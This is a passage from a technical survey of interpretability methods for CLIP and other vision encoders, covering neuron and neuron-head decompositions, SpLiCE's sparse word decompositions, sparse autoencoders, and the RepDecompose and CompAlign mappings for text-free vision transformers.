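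The candidate texts were the 10,000 most common English words, the 30,000 most common, or about 28,000 image descriptions written by ChatGPT. To test these lists, the researchers rebuilt the direction of every neuron in layer 9 from 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 texts. Accuracy increased with the number of texts and came close to the original accuracy with 128. Descriptions worked better than single words when few texts were used, but the difference disappeared with more texts.

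This result supports the long lists more than the short labels that people read. The joint space of ViT-B/32 has 512 dimensions, so 128 texts can span a quarter of them, while the published labels show only the first four texts. Here are four neurons from the paper:

| Neuron | Common words | Subjects of the image descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 391 | woodworking, −swelling, cedar, heirloom | wooden sled, cutting board, beach accessories, −syringe and surgical mask |
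| 2137 | refreshments, gelatin, sour, cosmopolitan | lime garnish, candies, −lifeboat equipment, melting popsicle |
| 2914 | motorhome, yacht, cirrus, cabriolet | stretch limousine, pinstriped suit, celebrity endorsement, Bullmastiff's neck folds |
| 974 | runners, races, −dolphin, expiration | −race, −running dog, −fishing competition, hammerhead shark |

Neuron 391 is mostly about wood, and neuron 2137 is mostly about sweets and drinks. Neuron 2914 is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated concepts. It moves the embedding toward both "yacht" and "cabriolet" (a type of car), and the pictures it affects most show both boats and cars. Its top 50 pictures also include subjects that the first four texts don't mention.

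The two lists for neuron 974 have opposite signs, probably because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary and came out differently in the two runs. Races rank above dolphins in the list of words but below sharks in the list of descriptions. In both lists, the neuron's direction separates races from sea animals, but only the neuron's top pictures can show which of the two it pushes toward when active.

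Images built on such mixed meanings misled the classifier in about 5% to 23% of cases, depending on the pair of classes. Images based on randomly chosen neurons misled it in at most about 1%.

The combined labels of a picture's active neurons can also describe the picture. In the examples Gandelsman and colleagues show, 29 to 59 neurons in layer 9 were active, and their combined top words fitted the objects and the setting. The top word usually came from only one or two of these neurons, so a single bad label could change the description.

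Later researchers have looked for units with clearer meanings. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) trained networks to rebuild CLIP's internal vectors from a few active units at a time, then scored each unit by how similar the pictures that activate it are. In a CLIP ViT-L/14, the best original unit scored 0.01 in every layer tested. With one of the two network designs, the best learned unit scored between 0.57 and 0.73 when there were as many learned units as original ones, and 1.00 when there were 64 times as many. With the other design, the best learned unit scored at least 0.83 in layers 11, 17 and 22 with equal numbers of learned and original units. Comparing equal numbers is fairer because the best of a larger set tends to score higher. In a user study, people agreed with the score 79% of the time about which of two sets of pictures was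 more focused on one concept.

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MICLIP*, label units by training a linear map from a model's internal vectors to CLIP's embeddings of the picture and the predicted class. For each ImageNet class, they set the five most relevant units in a CLIP ViT-B/16 to zero. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points for original units and 17.7 points for units from a sparse autoencoder, so the autoencoder's units carry much more of what CLIP uses to recognise a class. The original units in both studies are single entries of the token vectors, not MLP neurons, and neither study compares its labels with the second-order ones.

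### Segmenting images with neurons

A neuron's activations on the patches form a map of where its concept appears. To outline an object, Gandelsman and colleagues chose the 200 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose directions had the largest dot products with the class name, ignoring the sign. They averaged these neurons' activation maps, scaled the result from 0 to 1, and counted every patch above 0.5 as part of the object.

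On ImageNet-Segmentation, this method reached a pixel accuracy of 78.1, an mIoU of 59.0 and an mAP of 84.9, compared with 76.5, 58.1 and 84.1 for the 2023 patch heatmap. The gain in mAP is only 0.8. In the examples shown, the neuron maps cover more of the object, while the 2023 map highlights its most distinctive parts. *ConceptAttention* later scored higher on all three measures.

### Neuron-head pairs in ResNet-based CLIP

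Some of OpenAI's CLIP models use a ResNet, an older convolutional design, as their image encoder. A ResNet applies a non-linear function after each addition to its running total, so the final embedding is not a sum of layer outputs. But the encoder's last step is an attention layer, and *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) showed that this step can be split exactly.

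The ResNet's last convolutional block produces a grid of locations, each with one activation per neuron. The attention layer combines them using several heads. The contribution of neuron $n$ through head $h$ is

$$r^{n,h}(I) = \Big(\sum_{i} a_i^{h}(I)\, z_{i,n}(I)\Big)\, W_{VO}^{n,h}$$

where $a_i^h$ is the attention weight on location $i$, $z_{i,n}$ is the neuron's activation there (plus a position embedding), and $W_{VO}^{n,h}$ is the row of the head's matrix that belongs to the neuron. Adding up these contributions over all neurons and heads gives the image embedding. The model RN50x16 has 3,072 neurons in the last block and 48 heads, which makes 147,456 pairs.

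A neuron-head pair can be more specific than the neuron or the head alone. With only 48 heads, each head has to handle many concepts, and a neuron's total contribution is the sum of 48 vectors, one through each head, that can point in different directions. A pair includes only one head, so its contribution is always a multiple of the same vector.

Bu and Gandelsman confirmed this by replacing the contributions with approximations along one or more directions:

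| Approximation | ImageNet accuracy, RN50x16 (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 70.7 |
| Pairs, one direction each | 70.7 |
| Neurons, one direction each | 66.9 |
| Neurons, two directions each | 69.0 |
| Neurons, four directions each | 70.0 |

The result for neurons is more informative than the result for pairs, which follows from the formula. It shows that the 48 paths of a ResNet neuron differ enough to affect classification, whereas in ViT-B/32 one direction per neuron was nearly enough.

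A fixed 20% of the pairs carries most of the information, since averaging the other 80% lowered accuracy by only about 5%. When Bu and Gandelsman kept the top 10% of each kind of component, accuracy was nearly 38 points higher with pairs than with neurons. That comparison favours pairs, because 10% of them is about 14,700 pairs, which can involve far more neurons than the 307 kept in the other test.

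The best example of a specific pair is neuron 624 with head 21. The neuron's top pictures show butterflies, and its words are "wings", "butterfly" and "kite". The head's words are "slr", "vantage" and "jetta", which have no obvious theme. The pair's top pictures show something narrower than the neuron's, clothing with butterflies on it. But the pair's words are "butterfly", "−roses" and "grizzlies", which don't mention clothing, and its direction is much closer to the text "butterfly" than to "butterfly clothing".

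Bu and Gandelsman looked for more such cases in six neurons, drawn at random from 30 whose directions closely matched some English word. ChatGPT compared the top pictures for each pair with those for its neuron, and the researchers then checked the most promising pairs, about five of the 48 per neuron. They found narrower concepts in all six neurons. This doesn't show how common such pairs are, because the researchers chose neurons with clear meanings and didn't check a random sample of pairs.

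Many pairs still have mixed meanings. Bu and Gandelsman measured how tightly the embeddings of the top ten pictures cluster for each neuron and each pair. They found far more pairs than neurons with tight clusters, but there are 48 times as many pairs, so the higher count does not mean that a typical pair is more specific than a typical neuron.

For segmentation, they multiplied each neuron's activation map by its paired head's heatmap for the class name, then summed the results over the 20,000 neuron-head pairs closest to that name. On PASCAL Context, where a model has to label everything in the picture, this scored 26.2 mIoU, compared with 22.8 for MaskCLIP, the best earlier method they tested on the same ResNet. Neuron maps alone scored 16.5 and head maps alone 24.7. In one picture, the neuron maps for "dog" also highlighted a cat, which the multiplication suppressed. Using only the 100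 closest pairs lowered the score to 20.0, so the method depends on adding up many loosely related pairs. A leading method for vision transformers scored 40.1.

Pairs can also show how a dataset changes over time. On Stanford Cars, Bu and Gandelsman took the five pairs closest to a word and measured their share of each embedding's length. This share correlated at 0.85 with whether a car was yellow and at 0.71 with whether it was a convertible.

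### What second-order effects leave out

The second-order formula uses the attention weights from the actual run, so it counts the information from a neuron that heads pass on, but not the neuron's effect on those weights. Jiang and colleagues found that the few CLIP neurons that create high-norm tokens do change attention. When the researchers copied these neurons' highest activation to a randomly chosen patch, the class token's attention moved to that patch. Doing the same with random neurons had little effect. A list of texts for one of these neurons would miss its main function, which is to control attention rather than represent something in the picture.

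Bu and Gandelsman found similar neurons in the ResNet. Its class token always attends strongly to the last location in the grid, and fewer than 18 neurons control how strongly.

The formula also omits neurons' effects on one another. If a neuron in layer 8 activates one in layer 9, the later neuron's second-order effect does not count toward the earlier one. Neurons can also suppress one another. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that a neuron that pushes toward "dog" might stay inactive when another pushes toward "frog". They did not measure such interactions, so a neuron's label describes what it adds when active but not which other neurons activate or suppress it.

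## Writing an image embedding as a short list of weighted words

SpLiCE, which Bhalla and colleagues published in 2024, describes the final embedding of one image rather than a part of the encoder. It writes the embedding as a sum of a few word embeddings, each multiplied by a positive weight. A photograph of a dog on a lawn might become 0.3 "dog", 0.2 "grass" and 0.1 "frisbee". The method requires no training and no access to the encoder's layers, so it also works on CLIP models with a ResNet encoder.

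### Building the vocabulary

Bhalla and colleagues took their words from the captions of LAION-400M, an open collection of 400 million image-text pairs. They left out unsafe captions and pruned the vocabulary until no two entries had embeddings with a cosine similarity above 0.9. They also dropped two-word phrases whose embeddings nearly matched the average of the two words' embeddings, since these add nothing new. They kept the 10,000 most frequent single words and the 5,000 most frequent two-word phrases that remained.

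The main model used with SpLiCE, an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, has a joint space of 512 dimensions. The vocabulary has about 29 times as many directions, so there are countless ways to write the same embedding as a weighted sum. SpLiCE chooses among them by preferring sums with few words.

### Centring images and words

To correct for the modality gap, SpLiCE subtracts the average embedding of the MSCOCO training photographs from each image embedding and the average embedding of the vocabulary from each word embedding. It then rescales every vector to length 1. To turn a weighted list of words back into an image embedding, it rescales the weighted sum of the word vectors to length 1, adds the image average and rescales again.

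Subtracting the average image embedding could remove useful content. To check, Bhalla and colleagues ran SpLiCE on that average and got "flickr", "posed", "pics", "angle view" and "last post". These words mostly describe photographs posted online, so centring probably removes little about any particular picture. However, the average depends on the collection. If a researcher centred X-rays with an average taken from everyday photographs, the embeddings would keep whatever X-rays have in common, and the same words would probably appear in every list.

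### Solving for the weights

Let $z$ be the centred image embedding, $C$ the matrix whose columns are the centred word embeddings, and $w$ the list of weights. Ideally, SpLiCE would find the smallest number of words whose sum has a cosine similarity with $z$ above some threshold. That would mean searching through an enormous number of word combinations, so Bhalla and colleagues solve an easier problem:

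$$\min_{w \ge 0}\; \|Cw - z\|^2 + 2\lambda \sum_j w_j$$

The first term measures how far the weighted sum is from the embedding. The second grows with the total weight, at a rate set by the penalty $\lambda$. A word gets a positive weight only if including it reduces the first term by more than it increases the second, so most words end up with a weight of exactly zero. This method, called the lasso, sets all the weights together, whereas TextSpan and matching pursuit add one word at a time.

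Suppose the vocabulary has two words with perpendicular embeddings, "dog" at (1, 0) and "grass" at (0, 1), and the image embedding is $z$ = (0.8, 0.6). The objective then splits into a separate problem for each word. For "dog", the quantity to minimize is $(w_1 - 0.8)^2 + 2\lambda w_1$, which is lowest at $w_1 = 0.8 - \lambda$, or at zero if that number is negative. For "grass", the best weight is $0.6 - \lambda$, or zero if that is negative.

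| Penalty λ | Weight of "dog" | Weight of "grass" | Cosine of the sum with z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.997 |
| 0.65 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.80 |

The penalty lowers every weight by the same amount, which makes the weighted sum too short, so SpLiCE rescales it. The penalty also exaggerates the relative differences between words. In the embedding, "dog" is 1.33 times as strong as "grass", but at a penalty of 0.25 its weight is 1.57 times as large. The weights are therefore better for ranking words than for measuring their shares of the embedding.

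### When a short list exists

Bhalla and colleagues name four conditions under which an image embedding is exactly a short positive sum of text embeddings:

1. Each picture or text contains only a few concepts.
2. CLIP encodes those concepts and ignores everything else, such as camera angle, lighting or the choice between synonyms.
3. The embedding is linear in the concepts, so the embedding of a combination is the sum of its parts.
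4. A picture and a text with the same concepts have the same embedding.

Their proof adds a fifth condition, that the embedding of a single word gives the direction of its concept. A word with two meanings, such as "crane", would violate it. They do not expect the conditions to hold exactly but use them to judge when a decomposition is appropriate.

The first condition is plausible for simple photographs. With lists of 20 to 35 words, zero-shot accuracy fell only from 67% to 66% on a dataset of scenes and from 90% to 86% on Caltech101, a dataset of single-object images. On VOC 2007, whose images often show several objects, it fell from 92% to 83%.

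The second condition does not hold, because CLIP does encode how a picture was taken. For example, the list for one close-up includes "macro shot", and the list for a black-and-white photograph includes "blackandwhite bw". Bhalla and colleagues also attribute the low cosine similarity between the original and rebuilt embeddings to non-semantic information. The rebuilt embeddings still classify well.

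They consider the third condition the most important and tested it by combining inputs. For images, they placed one picture in the top left quarter of a blank image and another in the bottom right. For text, they put one caption after the other. They embedded the combined input, then looked for the weighted sum of the two separate embeddings that came closest to the joint one.

| Inputs | Weight of the first | Weight of the second | Cosine with the joint embedding |
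|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet pictures | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-100 pictures | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| MIT States pictures | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| MSCOCO captions | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.88 |

Weights close to 0.5 mean that the joint embedding lies near the average of the two. Two unrelated MSCOCO photographs already have a cosine of about 0.3 before centring, so by chance the best sum of two unrelated photographs would have a cosine of about 0.37 with a third. The measured 0.76 is far above that, but it still leaves about 42% of the joint embedding's squared length unexplained, compared with 23% for text, where the cosine is 0.88. The test covers only things placed side by side. SpLiCE also adds up properties of a single object, such as "poodle" and "black dog", and these may combine differently.

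The fourth condition fails without centring because of the modality gap. After centring, the average cosine similarity is zero among images, among texts and between the two groups. This is weak evidence of alignment, because subtracting each group's average almost guarantees it. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) looked for directions that images and captions share in CLIP and three other models. They trained sparse autoencoders, which learn their own dictionary of directions, on both kinds of embedding. Nearly all the activation was in directions that were active almost only for images or almost only for captions.

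Pictures and captions may still share meaning despite that result. Many of the learned directions barely separate the two groups, but an autoencoder keeps only the strongest responses to each input, so a slight difference between the groups can become all-or-nothing. The alignment therefore seems good enough for words to describe pictures but not to rebuild an image embedding exactly. Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, that the different geometries of image and text embeddings prevent a full reconstruction.

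### Why the weights cannot be negative

Gandelsman and colleagues allowed negative weights when they described neurons, which produced entries such as "−dolphin". It is hard to say what "−tiger" would mean in a description of a picture.

CLIP does not place antonyms in opposite directions, which would give them a cosine similarity of −1. Bhalla and colleagues embedded 71 pairs of antonyms and found an average similarity of 0.72 before centring and 0.14 after. A negative weight on "day" therefore does not mean "night", so the vocabulary has to include both words. Putting "not" before a word does not reverse its direction either. The average similarity between a word and its negated form was 0.87 before centring and 0.61 after.

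Allowing negative weights brought the rebuilt embeddings slightly closer to the originals, but the words matched human captions less well. The extra words often named things that were not in the picture.

### How many words to use

In the experiments, penalties of about 0.2 to 0.3 gave 5 to 20 words per picture. The number of words varies because the penalty is the same for every picture. Bhalla and colleagues justify short lists by citing studies which found that people describe objects with up to 20 properties and best understand explanations that use fewer than 32 concepts.

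Longer lists preserve more of what CLIP can do. With 512 words, ImageNet accuracy was 55.2%, the same as with the original embeddings, but a list that long is impractical to read. The right length also depends on the model. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) describes embeddings with longer phrases, such as "butterfly feeding on a flower". It found that the same number of concepts rebuilds the 768-dimensional embeddings of ViT-L/14 less accurately than the 512-dimensional ones of ViT-B/32.

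Readers seem to find short lists useful. In a user study, Bhalla and colleagues showed people six-word explanations of 20 correctly classified ImageNet pictures. Participants rated SpLiCE's words as more informative and more relevant to the picture than those from two methods that choose concepts for a specific classification task.

### Which words to use

The size of the vocabulary matters more than its source. On CIFAR-100, 10,000 words from MSCOCO captions worked almost exactly as well as 10,000 from LAION, while the top 5,000 from either source gave lower accuracy. But a set of concepts written by a language model did much worse in accuracy and reconstruction.

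Most words SpLiCE picks are nouns. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that a noun often includes the adjectives a person might expect, since "lemon" already covers "yellow" and "fruit". A list without a colour word therefore doesn't mean that CLIP failed to encode the colour.

SpLiCE handles rare species poorly because their names are often too long or too uncommon for its vocabulary, as with the ImageNet classes "red-breasted merganser" and "American Staffordshire terrier". Common words can sometimes replace the name. SpLiCE accurately describes curly-coated retrievers as "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog", but such a description may not be enough to tell one breed from a similar one.

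Peirone and colleagues found that replacing the embeddings of a CLIP ViT-B/32 with SpLiCE's reconstructions lowered ImageNet accuracy from 61.9% to 42.9%. The reconstructions led to the same prediction as the original embeddings for 51% of ImageNet pictures, but only 26% of pictures in a collection of flower species.

Adding the ImageNet class names to the vocabulary raised accuracy considerably in Bhalla and colleagues' tests. This makes sense for tagging pictures of birds but is less helpful for explaining a classification, because a list that consists mainly of "red-breasted merganser" repeats the class name without describing what the bird looks like.

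### Why a fitting word can get no weight

When two words have similar embeddings, giving weight to one leaves less for the other. Suppose a picture of a tiger has a cosine of 0.8 with "tiger" and 0.6 with "animal", and the two words have a cosine of 0.7 with each other. With a penalty of 0.25, "tiger" alone gets a weight of 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55. That accounts for 0.55 × 0.7 = 0.385 of the match with "animal", leaving 0.215, which is less than the penalty. So "animal" gets a weight of zero, although on its own it would have had 0.35.

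Zhou and Gerych (2026) found in *ConceptBasis* that SpLiCE often gives zero weight to words that apply to a picture. They used the THINGS collection of object photographs and had a multimodal language model decide which of 256 concepts applied to each object. Of these concepts, 174 were also in the SpLiCE vocabulary they used. At a penalty of 0.25, SpLiCE chose an average of 13.5 words per picture. Averaged over the concepts, a concept's word had zero weight in 92.7% of the pictures it applied to, and 41 of the 174 words had zero weight in every picture they applied to. One picture's list included "tiger", "snowy" and "wildlife" but not "animal", and another's included "tortilla" but not "edible".

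They also measured how well a word's weight separates pictures that have the concept from pictures that don't. SpLiCE scored 0.536 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Directions computed from labelled pictures scored 0.907, but the comparison favours them, partly because they came from a newer encoder, SigLIP 2. Many of the 174 words are general properties, which SpLiCE tends to replace with the name of the object. The result is still strong evidence that a picture can have a concept even when the word for it is missing from the list. Someone searching a collection for pictures of animals would do better to compare each image embedding directly with the embedding of "animal".

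### Finding patterns in a dataset

Averaging the lists for many pictures summarizes a dataset without needing labels for its properties. Bhalla and colleagues did this for the classes "woman" and "man" in CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. "Swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts for women. For men, the only clothing words among the top 50 were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". They then looked through the pictures and found that at least 70 of the 600 in the "woman" class showed women in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed.

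The same method linked monarch butterflies in ImageNet with "lilac flowers", and nearly half of the validation pictures of monarchs do contain purple flowers. A frequent word can also come from CLIP's associations. For example, "doll" was among the top seven concepts for kimonos, though all the pictures showed real people. The lists are therefore useful for deciding what to check, but someone still has to look at the pictures.

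### Editing by deleting words

A researcher can remove a property from an embedding by setting the weights of the words that describe it to zero and rebuilding the embedding from the rest. Bhalla and colleagues tried this with "glasses" and "eyewear" on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and measured how well CLIP could still recognise glasses and gender.

| Classifier and embedding | Gender accuracy | Glasses accuracy |
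|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, original CLIP | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Zero-shot, SpLiCE | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Zero-shot, SpLiCE without glasses words | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Trained linear classifier on SpLiCE weights | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| The same classifier without glasses words | 0.85 | 0.59 |

The edit is fairly selective, since zero-shot accuracy fell by 19 points on glasses and by only one point on gender. But it may not remove all the information about glasses. If half the people in the test wore glasses, guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50, so a score of 0.69 would mean that other words still carried some of that information. This is likely because weight can be split among similar words, and deleting "glasses" leaves the related words in place.

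Bhalla and colleagues also edited a classifier trained on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on matching and mismatched backgrounds. In the training pictures, the average weight of "bamboo" was 0.0196 for landbirds and 0.0007 for waterbirds, which showed that the word stood for a land background. Removing "bamboo", "forest", "hiking", "rainforest" and all phrases containing "forest" raised accuracy on waterbirds over land from 48% to 60% and lowered accuracy on landbirds over land by one point. These numbers are not comparable with those for removing location heads, because that edit used zero-shot classification. An advantage of editing words is that the researcher can see exactly which concepts are removed.

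### Learning the dictionary from data

SpLiCE fixes the directions in advance and solves only for the weights. A sparse autoencoder learns both the directions and the weights from a large set of embeddings, and a researcher then has to work out what each learned direction, or atom, means. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) shows that dictionaries learned without labels and dictionaries built from human-chosen concepts have the same geometry. Both describe an embedding as a sum of directions with positive weights. The vectors these sums can reach form a cone, and the two approaches differ only in how they choose it. For the words at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane where both coordinates are positive.

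A cone can contain a concept even if no atom represents it. The atoms (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) add up to (1.6, 0), so they can rebuild a concept at (1, 0), although neither points in that direction. To see how much this matters, Rocchi and colleagues compared autoencoders with models trained on concepts that people or AI systems had labelled. They used three vision encoders, none of them CLIP, and included untrained autoencoders with random atoms as a control. These are the results on ImageNet:

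| Encoder | Autoencoder | Coverage | Predictability | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Trained | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50 | Random | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| ViT-B/16 | Trained | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| ViT-B/16 | Random | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| DINOv2 | Trained | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| DINOv2 | Random | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Coverage is the share of the labelled concepts' squared length that positive sums of atoms can rebuild. Predictability measures how well the atoms' activations predict the labelled concepts' scores, and alignment measures how closely single atoms match single concepts. Random atoms score highest on coverage by a wide margin because they point in all directions, but they score worse on the other two measures. The ability to rebuild a vector is therefore poor evidence that the pieces are meaningful. This also applies to SpLiCE, whose 15,000 words point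 in many directions.

When Rocchi and colleagues let more of an autoencoder's atoms be active at once, it recovered more of the labelled concepts, but each atom aligned less closely with a single concept. A dictionary about twice as large as the embedding was the best compromise.

Learned atoms fit the model's own embeddings and can represent visual patterns that no common word describes, but another training run may find different atoms. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five autoencoders with 4,096 atoms each on the same SigLIP2 embeddings, changing only the random starting point. After they matched the atoms of different runs as well as possible, the average similarity was 0.16 across all atoms, but 0.92 for the 512 most-used atoms, which accounted for about 99% of the activation. Common concepts such as "red" therefore tend to recur across runs, while rare ones such as "yaks" may appear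 in one run and not in the next.

Descriptions that use the same fixed vocabulary can be compared directly, weight by weight. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) used SpLiCE to compare text embeddings in this way before and after prompt learning, which adapts CLIP by training the prompt's vectors instead of choosing its words. *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026) applied the same procedure to models that embed geographic locations.

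### Naming the atoms afterwards

The simplest way to name a learned atom is to find the word with the nearest embedding, but this again requires a vocabulary. *MedSAE* (2025), which studies a medical version of CLIP, found a good list of medical terms too difficult to build, so it had a language model summarise the images that activated each atom. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) also took names from images, then had a language model score the candidates and discarded those that were hard to see or described only the background. This filtering gives cleaner names but leaves part of the embedding undescribed. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that autoencoders cover a limited range of concepts, and that its results depend on how accurately a separate labelling tool names the atoms.

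Names can also be wrong in ways a fixed vocabulary would not prevent. In an example from *Conceptualizing Embeddings* (Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues, 2026), an autoencoder described a photograph of a dog with the words "marley" and "petrol". The paper's method, CEDAR, learns a rotation of the embedding space that concentrates each embedding in a few coordinates, then names each coordinate after the nearest word. It described the same photograph with "dog", "husky" and "wolf", and participants in the paper's user studies preferred its words overall. A rotation loses no information if all the coordinates are kept, but it gives only as many concepts as the embedding has dimensions, far fewer than SpLiCE's 15,000.

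*Sparse CLIP* (2026) avoids separate dictionaries by training CLIP itself to produce sparse embeddings. It names each feature after the words that activate it most, chosen from a list of 98,619 words. A feature's words and pictures usually agree, but the pictures for one named "British" show currency, buildings and food, while its words are mostly names of cities.

Other methods keep the names fixed and learn the directions or the weights. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) learns a direction for each named concept, such as "feathers" or "metal". Peirone and colleagues keep the word embeddings but train a network to weight them, so that pictures with similar embeddings get similar lists. Predictions from their rebuilt embeddings matched CLIP's for 60% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 51% for SpLiCE, and for 42% of flower pictures, compared with 26%.

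Zhou and Gerych train small networks that reshape the embeddings so that the directions of their 256 concepts overlap less. Their method scored 0.868 at detecting whether a named concept is present, compared with 0.536 for SpLiCE. But the resulting coordinates describe the reshaped embeddings, so they are less direct evidence of how the original model represents an image.

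## Applying the method to vision models trained without text

Many image encoders are trained without text. DINO and DINOv2 are self-supervised, meaning that they learned from unlabelled pictures, while DeiT, Swin and MaxViT learned to sort ImageNet pictures into classes. The methods for CLIP don't work directly on these models for two reasons. First, the models have no text encoder, so there are no word embeddings to compare their vectors with. Second, some of them process pictures differently. Swin computes attention within small windows and merges neighbouring patches between layers, and MaxViT combines local and long-range attention with convolutions. A model may also average all its tokens at the end instead of using a class token, so CLIP's formula for a head's contribution doesn't apply.

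Balasubramanian and colleagues addressed both obstacles in 2024. Their RepDecompose algorithm splits the embedding of almost any vision transformer into contributions from the model's components, and their CompAlign method maps those contributions into CLIP's joint space, where a researcher can compare them with text.

### Mapping the whole embedding

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, had already connected such models to text with a single linear map. They ran the same ImageNet pictures through another model and through CLIP, then fitted a matrix $W$ and an offset $b$ that predict CLIP's embedding from the other model's:

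$$\min_{W,b}\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big\|W^{T} f(x)+b-f_{\text{CLIP}}(x)\big\|^2$$

Here $f(x)$ is the other model's embedding of picture $x$, and $D$ is the set of training pictures. The fit requires no labels. Moayeri and colleagues allowed only a linear map because a more flexible one could change the meaning of the embedding.

After the mapping, a model can classify pictures by comparing them with class names, as CLIP does. Self-supervised vision transformers trained only on ImageNet pictures sorted pictures into 17 broad categories with 85% accuracy. But the map applies only to the final embedding, so it cannot show which head or layer supplied a property.

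### Splitting the embedding automatically

A computer can record every operation that produced an embedding as a graph. RepDecompose starts at the embedding and works backwards through this graph. What it does at each step depends on the operation:

- At an addition, it follows both inputs and keeps their pieces separate.
- At a linear operation with one input, such as a projection, it splits the input into pieces and applies the operation to each.
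- Where the model sums over tokens or joins the outputs of several heads, it keeps one piece per token or head.
- At a non-linear operation, it stops and treats the output as a single piece.

Layer normalization is an exception. RepDecompose fixes its scale and divides constant offsets equally among the pieces, as Gandelsman and colleagues did for CLIP.

Suppose a model averages two tokens to get its embedding. A head adds (2, 0) to the first token and (0, 2) to the second, and an MLP adds (0, 4) and (2, 0). The tokens are then (2, 4) and (2, 2), and their average is (2, 3). RepDecompose averages each piece separately, which gives (1, 1) for the head and (1, 2) for the MLP, and these add up to the same (2, 3).

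The algorithm could also trace a component's indirect contributions through other components, but the number of terms grows very quickly. Balasubramanian and colleagues kept only direct contributions from attention heads and MLPs, and did not decompose MaxViT's convolutional blocks. They analysed the last 10 layers of DeiT, DINO and DINOv2, the last 12 of Swin and the last 20 of MaxViT, counting attention blocks and MLPs as separate layers. They combined everything earlier into one vector. They included more layers for MaxViT because averaging the outputs of its last four layers hardly affected accuracy.

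### One map for each component

CompAlign learns a separate linear map $f_i$ for each contribution $c_i$, so that the mapped contributions add up to a vector that points the same way as CLIP's embedding $z_{\text{CLIP}}$ of the same picture. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[1-\cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\; z_{\text{CLIP}}\Big)\Big] + \lambda\sum_i \big\|f_i^{T}f_i - I\big\|_F$$

The first term is the average cosine distance between the mapped embedding and CLIP's. The second is a penalty that is zero only if every map preserves all lengths and angles, as a rotation does. Its weight $\lambda$ was 1/768.

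Without the penalty, the map could change which property looks most important. Suppose a head's output has a variance of 4 along a direction for shape and 1 along a direction for texture. A map that stretches the texture direction threefold raises its variance to 9. TextSpan picks texts by variance, so it would list a description of texture first, even though the head's original output varies more with shape.

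Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore require that if one vector is no longer than another, its mapped version is also no longer, whether the two vectors go through the same map or different ones. They prove that this forces every map to satisfy $f_i^{T}f_i = kI$ with the same constant $k$. The proof takes three steps:

1. If two vectors have equal lengths, each is no longer than the other, so their mapped versions must also have equal lengths. A linear map with this property multiplies every length by the same factor.
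2. Sending the same vector through two different maps must also give equal lengths, so all the maps share that factor.
3. The dot product of two vectors can be computed from the lengths of their sum and difference. A map that multiplies all lengths by one factor therefore leaves angles unchanged, which makes it a rotation or reflection combined with a uniform scaling.

In practice, the maps meet this condition only approximately. A map to a shorter vector cannot meet it exactly, because it must shrink some directions to zero. For example, DeiT's embedding has 768 numbers, while the joint space of a CLIP ViT-B/16 has 512.

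The first term of the loss depends only on the sum of the mapped contributions, so it also doesn't fully determine the individual maps. If two heads always produced the same output, changing one map and making the opposite change to the other would leave the sum unchanged but could change both heads' labels. The penalty limits such changes but doesn't rule them out.

### Testing the labels against DeiT's own classifier

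Balasubramanian and colleagues could check the labels for DeiT because its classifier stores one vector for each ImageNet class in DeiT's own embedding space. They ran TextSpan with these 1,000 vectors in place of text embeddings, which gave ten class names for each component without using CLIP. They then mapped the contributions into CLIP's space, ran TextSpan again with CLIP's embeddings of the same class names, and counted how many of the ten names matched.

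| Mapping from DeiT to CLIP | Share of exact matches | Cosine distance to CLIP's embedding |
|---|---|---|
| One map for all components | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| One map per component, no penalty | 0.155 | 0.18 |
| CompAlign | 0.185 | 0.17 |

CompAlign produces more than twice as many matches as a single map. Most of the gain comes from using separate maps, and the penalty adds another three percentage points.

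Even so, fewer than two in ten of the class names in CompAlign's lists also appear in DeiT's own lists. Two random lists of ten classes would share 1% of their names on average, so the mapped contributions clearly retain information about the components.

Counting only exact matches understates the agreement between the two lists, because ImageNet has many similar classes and a slight error in direction can replace one with another. For one randomly chosen component, the lists from DeiT's classifier and CompAlign shared bathtub, dining table and shoji screen. The classifier's list also had wardrobe, medicine cabinet, window shade, desk, barbershop, refrigerator and library, while the CompAlign list had filing cabinet and bookstore, which are close to wardrobe and library. A reader would probably guess from either list that the component responds to interiors. The CompAlign list also included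 a snorkel, a red wolf, a Norwich terrier and a mushroom, so the theme is more reliable than the individual words. Balasubramanian and colleagues do not report how often such near-matches occur across all components.

The test also covers only one model and only the names of ImageNet classes, so it doesn't show whether words for colours, textures or places are equally accurate.

### Scoring every component for every property

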